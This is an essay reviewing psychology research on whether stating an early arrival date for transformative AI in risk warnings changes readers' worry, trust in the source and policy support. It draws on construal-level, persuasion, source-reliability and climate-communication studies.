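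The experiment by Sánchez and colleagues suggests what more careful methods might find. They had students select the exact date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their life then. They excluded anyone who got the date wrong, and this and a few other exclusions left 485 of 520 people. On average, the one-year group chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 and the one-day group chose 12.60, an effect of 0.28 SD (0.10 to 0.46). One of the researchers, Alison Ledgerwood, also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, and she and her colleagues concede that the meta-analysis probably overestimated the effect.

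Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the form measures only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why and how. But it can detect a change in abstraction. They pretested five measures by telling people to think abstractly or concretely, and the form was the only one that worked as intended on a computer, with a difference of 1.42 SD. Evidence from a different measure supports the theory more. *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures* found that people whose language was more distant also used more abstract language, with a standardized association of 0.55. This is a correlation between two features of language, though, and can't show that distance caused the abstraction.

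A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but recommends revising the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring that it has passed or failed. For timeline framing, the size of the effect matters more than whether the theory passed or failed. The defenders may well be right that better methods produce a larger effect than 0.08 SD, but the carefully run student experiment still found less than a third of the original 0.92.

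### How a date could still change worry

By a rough calculation, making a risk more abstract would reduce fear only slightly. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* (2022) combines experiments on how people's feelings change when they think about an experience in different ways. Thinking abstractly weakened basic emotions, including fear, by 0.2 SD. If instructions to think abstractly typically increase abstraction by 1.42 SD, as they did in the pretest, each 1 SD increase in abstraction lowers fear by about 0.2 / 1.42 = 0.14 SD.

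If the effect of time is the original 0.92 SD, a distant date would lower fear through abstraction by about 0.13 SD. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would have a reasonable chance of detecting that. The reduction would be 0.04 SD with the students' 0.28 SD, and 0.01 SD with the multilaboratory estimate. Detecting even 0.04 SD reliably would take around 10,000 readers per leaflet. The calculation combines results from quite different experiments, so the figures are meaningful only to an order of magnitude.

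But a date could also affect worry without making the risk more abstract. In the same review, taking a distant perspective weakened basic emotions by 0.64 SD, three times as much as thinking abstractly did, so distance seems to calm people mainly through something other than abstraction. Those experiments asked people to step back from an emotional experience, which is a much stronger intervention than printing a year in a leaflet, and their published results may be inflated too. Still, they are a good reason not to infer from the failed replications that dates have no effect on worry.

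A date can also affect how much a risk worries readers even if they think about near and distant dates in equally abstract terms. A 60-year-old reader will be 63 in 2029 and 94 in 2060, and may reasonably worry less about a danger they don't expect to live to see. A parent may work out how old their children will be in each year.

The theory's experiments also used much shorter intervals than AI forecasts do. In the founding experiment and both larger tests described here, the distant condition was a year away, so by that standard both leaflets describe the distant future. Soderberg and colleagues found that the effect of time depended on the size of the gap, but comparing three years with 34 is very different from comparing tomorrow with next year.

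An early date probably would not supply the missing detail either. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, people think about love and celebration when a friend's wedding is a year away, and about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before. They can picture those details because they have been to weddings and now have to make arrangements. A reader who learns that uncontrollable AI may arrive in 2029 has never seen such a thing, and the leaflet gives them nothing to arrange.

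## How a reader revises beliefs after hearing an early date

A date is also information, so a reader who believes it has reason to revise their estimate of the risk, even if they picture the danger no more vividly than before. If they doubt the date, they have reason to revise their opinion of its source instead.

### If the reader believes the date

Suppose a reader thinks that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. For this reader, the risk of catastrophe by any given year is 10 percent of the chance that the AI has arrived by then. They initially put the chance of arrival at 20 percent by 2036 and 90 percent by 2100. A short-timeline message then raises their 2036 estimate to 80 percent and leaves their 2100 estimate unchanged.

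| Reader's view | Arrival by 2036 | Risk if it arrives | Risk by 2036 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 20% | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| After it, danger judged the same | 80% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| After it, danger judged greater | 80% | 15% | 12% | 13.5% |

In the second row, the risk by 2036 has quadrupled because the reader now expects the catastrophe they feared to come sooner, but their opinion of the AI hasn't changed. The risk by 2100 rises only if, as in the third row, the reader also decides that an early arrival is more dangerous, for instance because it leaves less time to prepare.

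A researcher who asks about the risk over "the next ten years" would record an increase whether or not readers changed their judgment of the danger, and might wrongly conclude that the message made AI seem more dangerous. If the question covers this century instead, readers who judge the danger the same as before would show no change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that they ignored the message. It is safer to ask readers both when they expect the technology and how likely a catastrophe is if it comes, because only the second answer shows whether their judgment of the danger has changed.

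Questions about worry usually don't specify a time period, so people assume their own. Someone thinking of the next few years will report more worry after hearing an early date, while someone thinking of their grandchildren's lives may not, even if both hold the same beliefs in the table.

If Menon and Zhang's question covered only the next decade, people who believed the 2026 date and expected employers to act on it had reason to give a higher answer, even if they thought AI no more harmful than before. In that case, the near absence of an effect is stronger evidence that few people held both beliefs.

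The table assumes that harm comes soon after the technology arrives. If a reader expects a 15-year delay, an early arrival adds almost nothing to their estimate of the risk by 2036.

### Claims far from the reader's own view

Most readers won't raise a probability estimate from 20 percent to 80 percent because of a leaflet. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how persuasion depends on discrepancy, the gap between a message's claim and what a person already believes. According to social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, people see a claim far from their own view as even farther away than it is, and reject it. A claim close to their view leaves little room for change, so claims at a middle distance should change beliefs the most.

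Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko tested this in 1966 with essays recommending between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. When they attributed the essay to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, readers' opinions shifted most if it recommended one hour. When they attributed it to the director of a YMCA, the largest shift came at three hours. Recommendations more extreme than these persuaded readers less. By analogy, a respected scientist could persuade readers with a date that would be too early for an unknown campaigner to use.

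*Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change* (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021) found the same rise and fall in a more recent experiment. The researchers told 448 people about a fictitious bank robber and a guideline sentence of ten years. Participants then learned that a judge had imposed 15, 30 or 50 years, and gave the sentence they thought right. The 30-year decision raised their answers more than the 15-year decision did, but the effect weakened at 50 years. People also gave less weight to the judge's decision the further it was from their own view. The measure of weight included ratings of the judge's credibility, trustworthiness and expertise, so this is close to direct evidence that people trust a speaker less when a claim is far from what they believe.

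In the model that fitted best overall, though only narrowly, the listener averages their own position with the message's, and the weight on the message shrinks exponentially as the perceived gap grows. An invented example shows how this might work for dates. A reader who expects transformative AI in 2060 gives a message nearly the same weight as their own view when the gap is tiny, and that weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten years of gap. A message with a date of 2050 brings their expected date forward by 2.7 years. A message with a date of 2030 brings it forward by only 1.4 years, whereas a plain average would move it by 15 years.

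Huang and colleagues also varied what counted as extreme by telling participants that the longest past sentence for the crime was 15, 30 or 50 years. Those given a higher maximum ended up favoring longer sentences. In an earlier experiment by Fink and others, a moderately distant claim persuaded people more if they had just read an extreme one. A reader who has already seen a prediction of AI by 2027 may therefore find 2032 reasonable.

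This rise and fall does not appear in every study. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) had 157 British family doctors estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had bowel cancer, then showed them the estimate of a validated risk calculator. The two estimates differed by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors moved an average of 10.2 points toward the calculator. They moved more when its estimate was further from their own, and this increase slowed at large distances but never reversed. The average shift combines very different reactions, since the doctors ignored the calculator in 29 percent of cases and adopted its exact figure in 27 percent.

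Other research on advice is just as divided. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one study in which people gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate, one in which they gave it more, and one in which distance made no difference. Its explanation is that a large gap can make people doubt either the adviser or themselves. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 data sets and found that people move 39 percent of the way toward advice on average. Information about the adviser's quality predicted how far they moved better than any other factor studied.

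A doctor whose estimate is far from a cancer calculator's has good reason to think the error is their own. A member of the public reading a leaflet about AI may be just as unsure of their own forecast, but they have much less reason to trust the publisher. They didn't ask for the advice, and may suspect that the publisher wants donations or attention. For that reader, the sentencing experiment is probably the better guide, although a fictitious judge is also an imperfect stand-in.

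### What a claim reveals about its source

It can be rational to lose trust in someone because of what they claim, though it may look like stubbornness. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. You worry about what has happened to the sender if it's a family member, but you suspect a scam if it's an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask.

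Philosophers have built this reasoning into Bayesian models, which use the rules of probability to revise beliefs about both whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best known. In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one makes the claim with some fixed probability whether or not it is true. Hearing the claim lowers the reader's trust in the source if the probability the reader gave the claim beforehand is lower than that fixed probability.

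In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader hears that transformative AI is coming "soon" but doesn't know whether the speaker is a reliable source or a promoter. The reader gives each a 50 percent chance. A reliable source says "soon" with probability 0.9 if transformative AI really is coming soon and 0.1 if it isn't. A promoter says "soon" with probability 0.9 in either case.

Suppose a reader thought it 30 percent likely that AI would come soon. In 1,000 such situations, the source is reliable in 500 and a promoter in the other 500. AI is coming soon in 150 of the situations with a reliable source, and the source says so in 135. It isn't in the other 350, and the source mistakenly says "soon" in 35. In the 500 situations with a promoter, the reader hears "soon" 450 times, and it is true in 135 of them. The reader therefore hears "soon" 620 times in all. The claim is true in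 270 of these, or 44 percent, and the source is reliable in 170, or 27 percent.

By the same count, a reader who started at 2 percent hears "soon" in 508 situations. The claim is true in 18 of them (3.5 percent), and the source is reliable in 58 (11 percent). After hearing the claim, this reader considers an early arrival slightly more likely and trusts the source much less.

The same source now also claims that AI could be catastrophic. The reader initially gives this claim a 10 percent chance of being true and regards it as independent of the date. The probabilities that a reliable source or a promoter would make this claim are the same as those for the claim about the date.

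| What the reader heard first | Belief in "soon" | Trust in the source | Belief that AI could be catastrophic, after the second claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | Unchanged | 50% | 17% |
| "Soon", starting from 30% | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| "Soon", starting from 2% | 3.5% | 11% | 11% |

Without a date, the warning raises belief in the danger by about 7 percentage points. With a date, it raises belief by 3 points for the first reader and 1 point for the second, because hearing the date removes most of the trust that would have made the warning persuasive.

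Whether adding the date was a mistake still depends on what a survey asks. For the reader who started at 30 percent, the chance that AI will both come soon and be catastrophic is 5.0 percent after the undated warning and 5.6 percent after the dated one. A survey about the next ten years would show that the date slightly raised perceived risk, while a survey about whether AI is dangerous at all would show that it backfired. These figures may also understate the date's effect because they assume that timing and danger are independent, and a reader who accepts "soon" may think the danger greater for that reason.

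The example also shows that one message can widen a disagreement even when no one reasons badly. The readers began 28 points apart in their belief in "soon" and finished 40 points apart, and they now disagree about the source as well. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated communities whose members cared only about accuracy. The members polarized anyway when they used a common method of judging how accurate their sources were, and the effect grew with the size of the network.

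### Do people reason this way?

The best evidence comes from *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018). In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through a Swedish university, rated the reliability of various speakers from 0 to 10, read a claim by each and rated them again. For a bad cough, for example, a nurse might recommend drinking plenty of fluids, which is expected, or taking valium, which is not. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.12 points (interval 0.80 to 1.43), and expected ones raised them by 0.45.

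A replication with 79 American, Canadian and British participants confirmed the gain from expected claims but not the loss from unexpected ones. The estimated loss was only 0.2 points (the interval ran from a drop of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22). One possible reason is that the "unexpected" claims were not very surprising. In a companion experiment with the same materials and a similar sample, people rated them 4.31 out of 10 for convincingness before hearing who had made them, compared with 2.96 in the Swedish study. A forecast that a reader considers 2 percent likely would be a much stronger test of whether unexpected claims cause a loss.

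The third experiment is closest to the case of a date followed by a warning, and its materials never mentioned reliability. Participants read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and then rated a different claim by the same speaker. For example, the nurse recommends valium for a cough and then says that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. With 416 participants across all conditions, people found the second claim less convincing by 0.64 points out of 10 (0.24 to 1.05), or 0.38 SD, when the first had been unexpected rather than expected. Ratings were 0.56 points lower after an unexpected first claim than after no first claim, a difference that Collins and colleagues considered suggestive but not conclusive.

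A campaigner deciding whether to include a date would most like to see that comparison with no first claim settled. Still, the experiment shows that distrust can spread from one claim to the next without prompting. It is less clear how far distrust of a date would spread to a warning about danger, because a reader could easily think that someone is bad at forecasting but right about what uncontrolled AI could do.

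The illustration includes only reliable sources and promoters, so hearing "soon" can never make the reader think an early arrival less likely. Collins and colleagues did find that an endorsement can lower belief in a claim. When the speaker was untrustworthy, such as a drug addict recommending a cough remedy, belief fell by 0.72 points in the first study and 1.73 in the second. The other leading model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for this by including sources that are wrong more often than right. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a milder reaction, in which hearing that the Earth is flat makes the listener think it very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable.

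It is unclear how often hearing an early date would shift people's beliefs away from it. In the sentencing experiment, only 15 of 448 people ended up favoring a shorter sentence than they had at first, and they were no more common among those who read about the 50-year sentence. But Zhao and Fink found this boomerang effect in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, a study of 458 people, when a message went against their existing attitudes. Most people have no attitude toward the year 2029, so an early date seems more likely to persuade them weakly than to move them in the opposite direction. People who associate AI warnings with their political opponents might react differently.

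The models also treat belief as settled once the reader has done the calculation, but memory can change it later. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined studies of messages that came with a reason to discount them, such as an untrustworthy source. Under some conditions, these messages became more persuasive over time, especially if the arguments were strong and readers were able and motivated to think about them. A reader who dismisses "2029" because of its source might later remember the argument but forget who made it. A survey taken a minute after the message would not detect this delayed effect.

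People with the same prior may also respond differently. Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, showed participants fictitious studies of fictitious hypotheses and found that those who considered themselves more expert revised their beliefs less. Similarly, the doctors who were surest of their cancer estimates revised them least. This may matter for machine learning researchers, many of whom have their own forecasts.

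### Changing what the source says

If the model is right, a communicator has several ways, besides choosing a later year, to keep readers from discounting the warning. Each changes how strongly the statement suggests that it comes from a promoter.

A source can lose less trust when it gives an early date if it first gives evidence that readers can check. Collins and colleagues distinguish a source's endorsement, which is only as credible as the source, from evidence that the source passes on. Suppose a reader who sees a 2 percent chance that AI is coming soon is first shown independent test results that are nine times as likely if it is as if it isn't. The reader's belief rises to about 16 percent, whoever showed them the results. If the source then says "soon", belief rises to 25 percent and trust in the source falls to 20 percent, instead of to 11 percent without the test results. The order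 affects trust at the moment of reading because readers who see a date in the headline have not yet seen any reason to take it seriously.

Few readers can check a benchmark result, though, so they must still trust the source not to have cherry-picked or distorted it. Collins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a good argument from a reliable source convinced people more than the sum of the two separate effects. Good evidence would then persuade readers less when it came from a source they distrusted. Explaining a method doesn't always help either. The half of the doctors who read how researchers had built and tested the cancer calculator followed it no more closely than the other half.

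A source can also state a probability, such as "a 20 percent chance by 2030", which could move a skeptic further than a flat claim even though it may sound weaker. Suppose the 2 percent reader thinks that a careful forecaster would arrive at 20 percent about one time in 20, and that a promoter would name that figure just as rarely, preferring a confident "soon". Hearing it then leaves the reader's trust in the source at 50 percent. If the reader would adopt a careful forecaster's figure and ignore a promoter's, their belief rises to 11 percent, halfway between 2 and 20, compared with 3.5 percent after the flat claim.

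The advantage depends on promoters not also saying "20 percent." If they say it half the time, because it sounds scientific and is hard to prove wrong, trust falls to 9 percent and belief reaches only 3.6 percent, almost the same as with the flat claim. Collins and colleagues tested plain assertions, not probabilities, so their results don't show which assumption is closer to how readers think. Some readers may also hear "20 percent" as "it probably won't happen" and consider it no further.

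Finally, it matters what the speaker stands to gain. The promoter in the illustration, who says "soon" 90 percent of the time, might be a company raising money to build the technology. A law school, by contrast, has little to gain from announcing that AI will soon do the work of legal clerks. The next table changes only how often an unreliable source would say "soon".

| How often an unreliable source says "soon" | Reader starting at 30%: belief, trust | Reader starting at 2%: belief, trust |
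|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44%, 27% | 3.5%, 11% |
| 50% | 50%, 40% | 4.5%, 19% |
| 10% | 68%, 77% | 9%, 54% |

When a claim goes against the speaker's interest, even the skeptic ends up trusting the speaker slightly more than before. The same reasoning applies when a company that sells AI says its own product could be catastrophic. If the reader thinks an unreliable company would admit this only 10 percent of the time, the reader's belief in the danger rises from 10 percent to 36 percent, compared with 17 percent in the original example. But some readers suspect that companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. These readers treat the company as an ordinary promoter, so their belief in the danger rises only to 17 percent.

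A late date can make a speaker more credible. If readers expect people who talk about AI to exaggerate, someone who says "not soon" sounds less like a promoter. In the original illustration, trust would rise to 87 percent for the first reader and 90 percent for the second, and a subsequent warning would raise their belief in the danger to 33 and 36 percent. This is one possible explanation for Menon and Zhang's odd result for 2060, if that result was more than chance, but it requires readers to have already suspected the experts of hype.

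These calculations all concern trust before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, distinguish between revising trust in a source based on outcomes and revising it based on expectations. Until the forecast date arrives, readers have only their expectations, so they can lose trust in a source that later turns out to be correct.

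## From feeling that a risk is close to supporting action

The large replication of construal-level theory found that a date hardly changes how abstractly people think, but a date may still make a danger feel closer. Campaigners usually also want readers to worry about the danger, support a policy against it and perhaps sign a petition or give money. A message can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Few experiments have varied the date of an AI risk, but researchers have run many on illness and climate change, and some of those measured several steps at once.

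### Illness "every day" and "every year"

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, tested whether a health risk seems greater when a text describes it as striking people every day instead of every year. Both phrases refer to the present, so the illness itself is equally near in both versions. Students read one version, then estimated their own chance of being affected, from 0 to 100.

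| Risk | Students in the experiment | Own risk after "every day" | Own risk after "every year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 46 | 22 | 5 |
| Cell phone radiation | 64 | 68 | 26 |
| Heart disease | 153, in eight groups | 56 | 42 |

In the heart disease experiment, "every day" made the risk seem nearer and easier to picture than "every year" did. Readers of the "every day" version also reported more worry (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.1) and a stronger intention to take steps such as seeing a doctor or exercising (4.5, compared with 3.7). When the text was about people avoiding heart disease, the pattern reversed, and "every day" readers gave the lower estimate of their own risk (34, compared with 42), apparently because good news reassures people more when it seems near.

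The effects are suspiciously large. The difference for cell phones is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a one-word change. Only 32 people read each version, and published experiments this small tend to exaggerate effects.

The wording is also a problem, because Chandran and Menon gave no figures in the texts and wrote only that the hazard affects a significant number of people. A disease that affects a significant number of people every day presumably has many more victims than one that does so every year, so readers had good reason to think it more dangerous. Some students in the heart disease experiment read about "tomorrow" or "a year from now" instead, which avoids this problem and is closer to a timeline framing. They also estimated their own risk as higher for the nearer time (48, compared with 37), but the differences in worry and intentions fell just short of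 statistical significance.

### Bringing climate change closer

The climate experiment most like a test of AI timelines is Rickard, Yang and Schuldt's *Here and now, there and then* (2016). It used "departure dates", the years after which a place's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. Participants in New York State and Singapore read that the departure date of New York City or Singapore was 2020, 2047 or 2066.

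U.S. conservatives supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, according to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*. That scenario combined a nearby place with the most distant date in the experiment. The dates and places generally had less influence on liberals and on people in Singapore. In the University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016), Janet Yang, one of the researchers, suggested that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing." But neither university reports that the conservatives who read "2020" were more afraid or felt more helpless, and they may just have found 2066 easier to believe.

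This looks like Menon and Zhang's result for 2060 but adds little support for it. The University of Maine's *MPBN interviews Rickard about climate change communication study* reports about 400 participants across both countries. With three dates and two cities, there were six scenarios, so if half the participants were American and a third of the Americans were conservative, only about 11 American conservatives read each one. Yang herself said the study needed replicating.

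The same three researchers, Schuldt, Rickard and Yang, later ran a cleaner test in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018). Earlier experiments had often compared nearby impacts with distant ones that also differed in kind or severity. In this one, everyone considered the same impacts on the Maldives, but a visual task first made the islands seem nearer to the United States or farther away. People in the "near" group judged the Maldives to be closer and described the effects of climate change there in more concrete language, but they were no more supportive of climate policy than the "far" group.

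Other attempts fail at the first step, which is making the risk feel closer. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *'Going the distance'?*, note that experiments often fail to make climate change feel much closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, found that presenting it as closer socially or in time had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt.

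One reason may be that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, as Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) found by reviewing opinion polls in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*. The review covered 27 polls, and even in 1997 almost half of Americans thought climate change had already begun, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). The review also covered 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change felt, and found very little evidence that doing so increased climate action. In some other studies, people who thought climate change mainly affected faraway places were more willing to support action.

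Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *Proximising climate change reconsidered*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They argue that people rely more on fear when they think about nearby climate risks and more on their skepticism when they think about distant ones. Nearness would then change the reasons behind a decision without necessarily changing the decision. Similarly, readers given a long AI timeline might rely more on their general doubts about AI risk.

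Some evidence is positive. In an experiment in 63 countries, thinking about the consequences of climate change in one's own region was among the most effective ways to strengthen climate beliefs and policy support, the researchers report in Scientific American. Writing to a member of a future generation about one's climate actions today also worked well. In both exercises, people had to work out how the problem related to their own lives. A reader who sees "2029" in a leaflet doesn't have to do this, so these results are weak evidence for putting an early date in a warning.

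### Countdowns and deadlines

A writer can also make a date feel closer by giving the time remaining instead of the year. In *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025), some participants read that the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah by 2064, and others read that it would do so in 41 years. On a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), those who read "in 41 years" rated the time left at 2.17, and those who read "by 2064" rated it at 2.46, a difference of about 0.2 SD. Across three such comparisons, the effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 SD. It largely disappeared when the forecast was that a species would stay healthy.

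They also measured what people did. A news app sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". More people clicked on the "in 7 years" version (2.5 percent, compared with 1.9 percent). In another experiment, 295 people chose which of two charities would receive $100. Among those told how many years remained until the expected extinction of Andean bears, 54 percent chose the charity that protects the bears, compared with 41 percent of those told the date.

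Clicking on a notification takes little effort and may reflect curiosity. The charity experiment measured which cause people preferred, so it doesn't show that a countdown makes anyone more generous. Still, the results are useful for AI warnings because "in three years" and "by 2029" are the same forecast. Choosing the countdown may add some urgency without making the claim harder to believe. Yet 93 percent of the climate news articles Tetik and Faro analyzed used calendar dates. One practical reason is that a countdown goes out of date. The research has since appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, according to King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026).

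After a 2018 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, many news outlets announced that the world had 12 years left to prevent catastrophe. Critics, including some who had helped write the report, feared that this deadline would make people give up. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested whether it would with more than 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article with the deadline, a second read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

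Readers of the deadline article thought climate change was more severe than the control group did, and they were more supportive of political action. They also felt more able to act on it, individually and together, and Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign that they had given up.

Because the control group read nothing, these gains may come from the article as a whole rather than from the deadline. Only the deadline article raised support for political action relative to the control group, but the university reports no direct comparison of the two articles. People who read the refutation also felt more able to act, so that gain probably didn't depend on the deadline.

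The experiment is good evidence that "12 years left" didn't cause widespread despair, but applying it to AI takes more care because a deadline for action implies that acting before then will help. The forecast "AI able to do nearly all human work will probably arrive around 2029" doesn't indicate whether anyone can prevent harm from it. A closer equivalent to "12 years left" would be "governments have three years to agree on safety rules for AI."

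### When closeness changes opinions

In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments with the As-If Machine, the AI system that helped people write stories about their own lives, closeness changed opinions much more on satellites than on science funding. The contrast is sharper when the story writers are compared with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated. In that comparison, the stories raised closeness by 0.80 SD for science funding and 0.90 SD for satellites, but support rose by only 0.10 SD for science funding, which was not significant, and by 0.67 SD for satellites.

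Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions on science funding than on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes toward it (3.9 percent, compared with 0.7). Differences between participants are consistent with this. Among those who knew little about science funding, writing a story raised closeness by 0.55 SD and support by 0.32 SD compared with reading an expert's story. Among those who knew more, closeness rose by 0.16 SD and support hardly changed. Familiarity made less difference in the satellite experiment.

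This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody was randomly assigned to have firm or weak opinions. If it's right, a short AI timeline should have less effect on people who have followed the subject for years. It may also have less effect on opinions about AI in general, which is constantly in the news, than on opinions about a specific proposal that few people have considered, such as licensing the largest AI systems.

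In these experiments, each 1 SD increase in closeness was associated with 0.41 SD more support on science funding and 0.62 SD more on satellites. At those rates, if a countdown made an AI danger feel 0.2 SD closer, support would rise by roughly 0.08 or 0.12 SD. Even these small figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if closeness caused all of the extra support. The researchers measured closeness and support at the same time, and people who already care about satellites may both support protecting them and feel that the issue is close.

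Details in the stories could also hurt their credibility. In the science funding story, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist. That wait was the second most common reason people gave for the story's success, but it also ranked second among reasons for its failure, because many found it hard to believe. A precise AI date could divide readers in the same way. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A warning that dwells on the reader's job in 2029 might likewise lead readers to plan to retrain instead of supporting new laws.

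Feeling for the people affected may not change opinions either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed 1,654 American parents two possible climates in 2050, one after society had acted and one after it had not. One group read a factual report, a second read the same content as an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050, and a third read it as a letter from their own child, with the child's name and other details.

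Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. But support for a package of climate policies, measured on a seven-point scale, differed from the report group's by only −0.01 points for the stranger's letter (interval −0.20 to 0.18) and −0.05 for the child's (−0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. Donations were 3 to 4 percentage points more common after the letters, but the differences were not significant.

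Parents who felt more empathy tended to be more supportive, yet the letters raised empathy without raising support. One possible explanation is that the letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so this explanation is tentative. They also kept only parents who had read both scenarios, which left 659 people in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The parents who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report.

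All three versions were set in 2050, so the experiment tested the effect of a personal story, not of a nearer date. It measured two kinds of distance, whether people thought climate change would mainly affect strangers and how uncertain they thought its effects were, and the letters had little effect on either. The letters also left fear and motivation to act largely unchanged. Those two feelings correlated with policy support more strongly than most others, so a message that doesn't change them may have little chance of changing opinions.

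Describing a danger as more severe doesn't seem to increase support for action much. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, showed 3,019 people in Spain forecasts of warming by 2100 that ranged from 1.5°C to 4°C, with increasingly frequent extreme weather. People who saw the catastrophic forecasts were no more willing to support public spending on climate policies or to pay more tax for them. In a second experiment with 3,997 people, naming particular disasters made no consistent difference. The date was always 2100, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been too distant to seem urgent.

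Lukas Fesenfeld and Adrian Rinscheid also studied the effect of stressing urgency, using surveys and experiments with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States (*Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, 2021). People who saw climate change as more urgent were more likely to support low-cost policies, but emphasizing urgency was not enough to increase support. Menon and Zhang's finding that a warning about AI and jobs raised concern but not support for policies is therefore not unusual. In Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, Fesenfeld suggests that information might do more when combined with an experience such as sitting in a cold, badly insulated flat during a snowstorm.

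### Fear and fatalism

A message could also fail because it frightens people too much. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is a widely used account of how this might happen. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider their efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that they can carry it out.

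People who judge both threat and efficacy to be high try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who see a serious threat but nothing useful to do about it try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, is the extreme case of low efficacy.

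An AI date could affect both judgments in opposite directions. A reader who is given the date 2029 has more reason to expect that the danger will affect them, but less reason to think anyone can stop it in time. If they believe an AI treaty would take ten years to negotiate, a treaty offers them little hope if the date is 2029 but quite a lot if it is 2060. The model's predictions therefore depend on whether the leaflet also describes something useful to do.

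| Date in the leaflet | With an action the reader believes would help | With no such action |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | More worry and more support for action | More fear, then avoidance or denial |
| 2060 | Little reaction, because the threat seems remote | Little reaction |

Climate experiments give this account mixed support. According to Rodon and colleagues, one earlier study found that strong fear appeals can paralyze people, and another found that they reduced support for climate policies among right-leaning Americans. In the 63-country experiment, doom-and-gloom messages had no effect on climate beliefs or policy support, and they reduced the effort people put into a task that led to tree planting. This is roughly what the model predicts for a frightening message that suggests no action. In Kohl and Stenhouse's study, by contrast, participants felt more able to act after reading about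 a 12-year deadline.

In Chandran and Menon's cell phone experiment, some students read about easy precautions, such as using a hands-free device, and others about harder ones, such as keeping calls short. The harder precautions reduced students' interest in learning more and signing up for a newsletter when the risk was described as occurring "every year", but not when it was described as occurring "every day". This seems to contradict the model, which suggests that a serious threat with a difficult remedy should put people off. But the students rated even the harder precautions at only 3.3 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 2.7 for the easy ones. Keeping a phone call short is far easier than preventing an AI catastrophe, so the experiment can't show what happens when people feel helpless.

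No experiment appears to have tested this account with AI dates. The published descriptions of Menon and Zhang's study mention no question about whether people felt that they or their government could do anything, so the reported results can't show whether an early date made some readers fatalistic.

Fatalism also complicates the disbelief explanation. A reader who calls the 2029 forecast nonsense may have found it implausible from the start, or may be rejecting it because it is frightening and they see no way to prevent the outcome. Either reader could report less trust in the speaker, but a communicator may need to respond to them differently. A later date might reassure the first reader, while the second might accept the original date if the message also offered a credible action.

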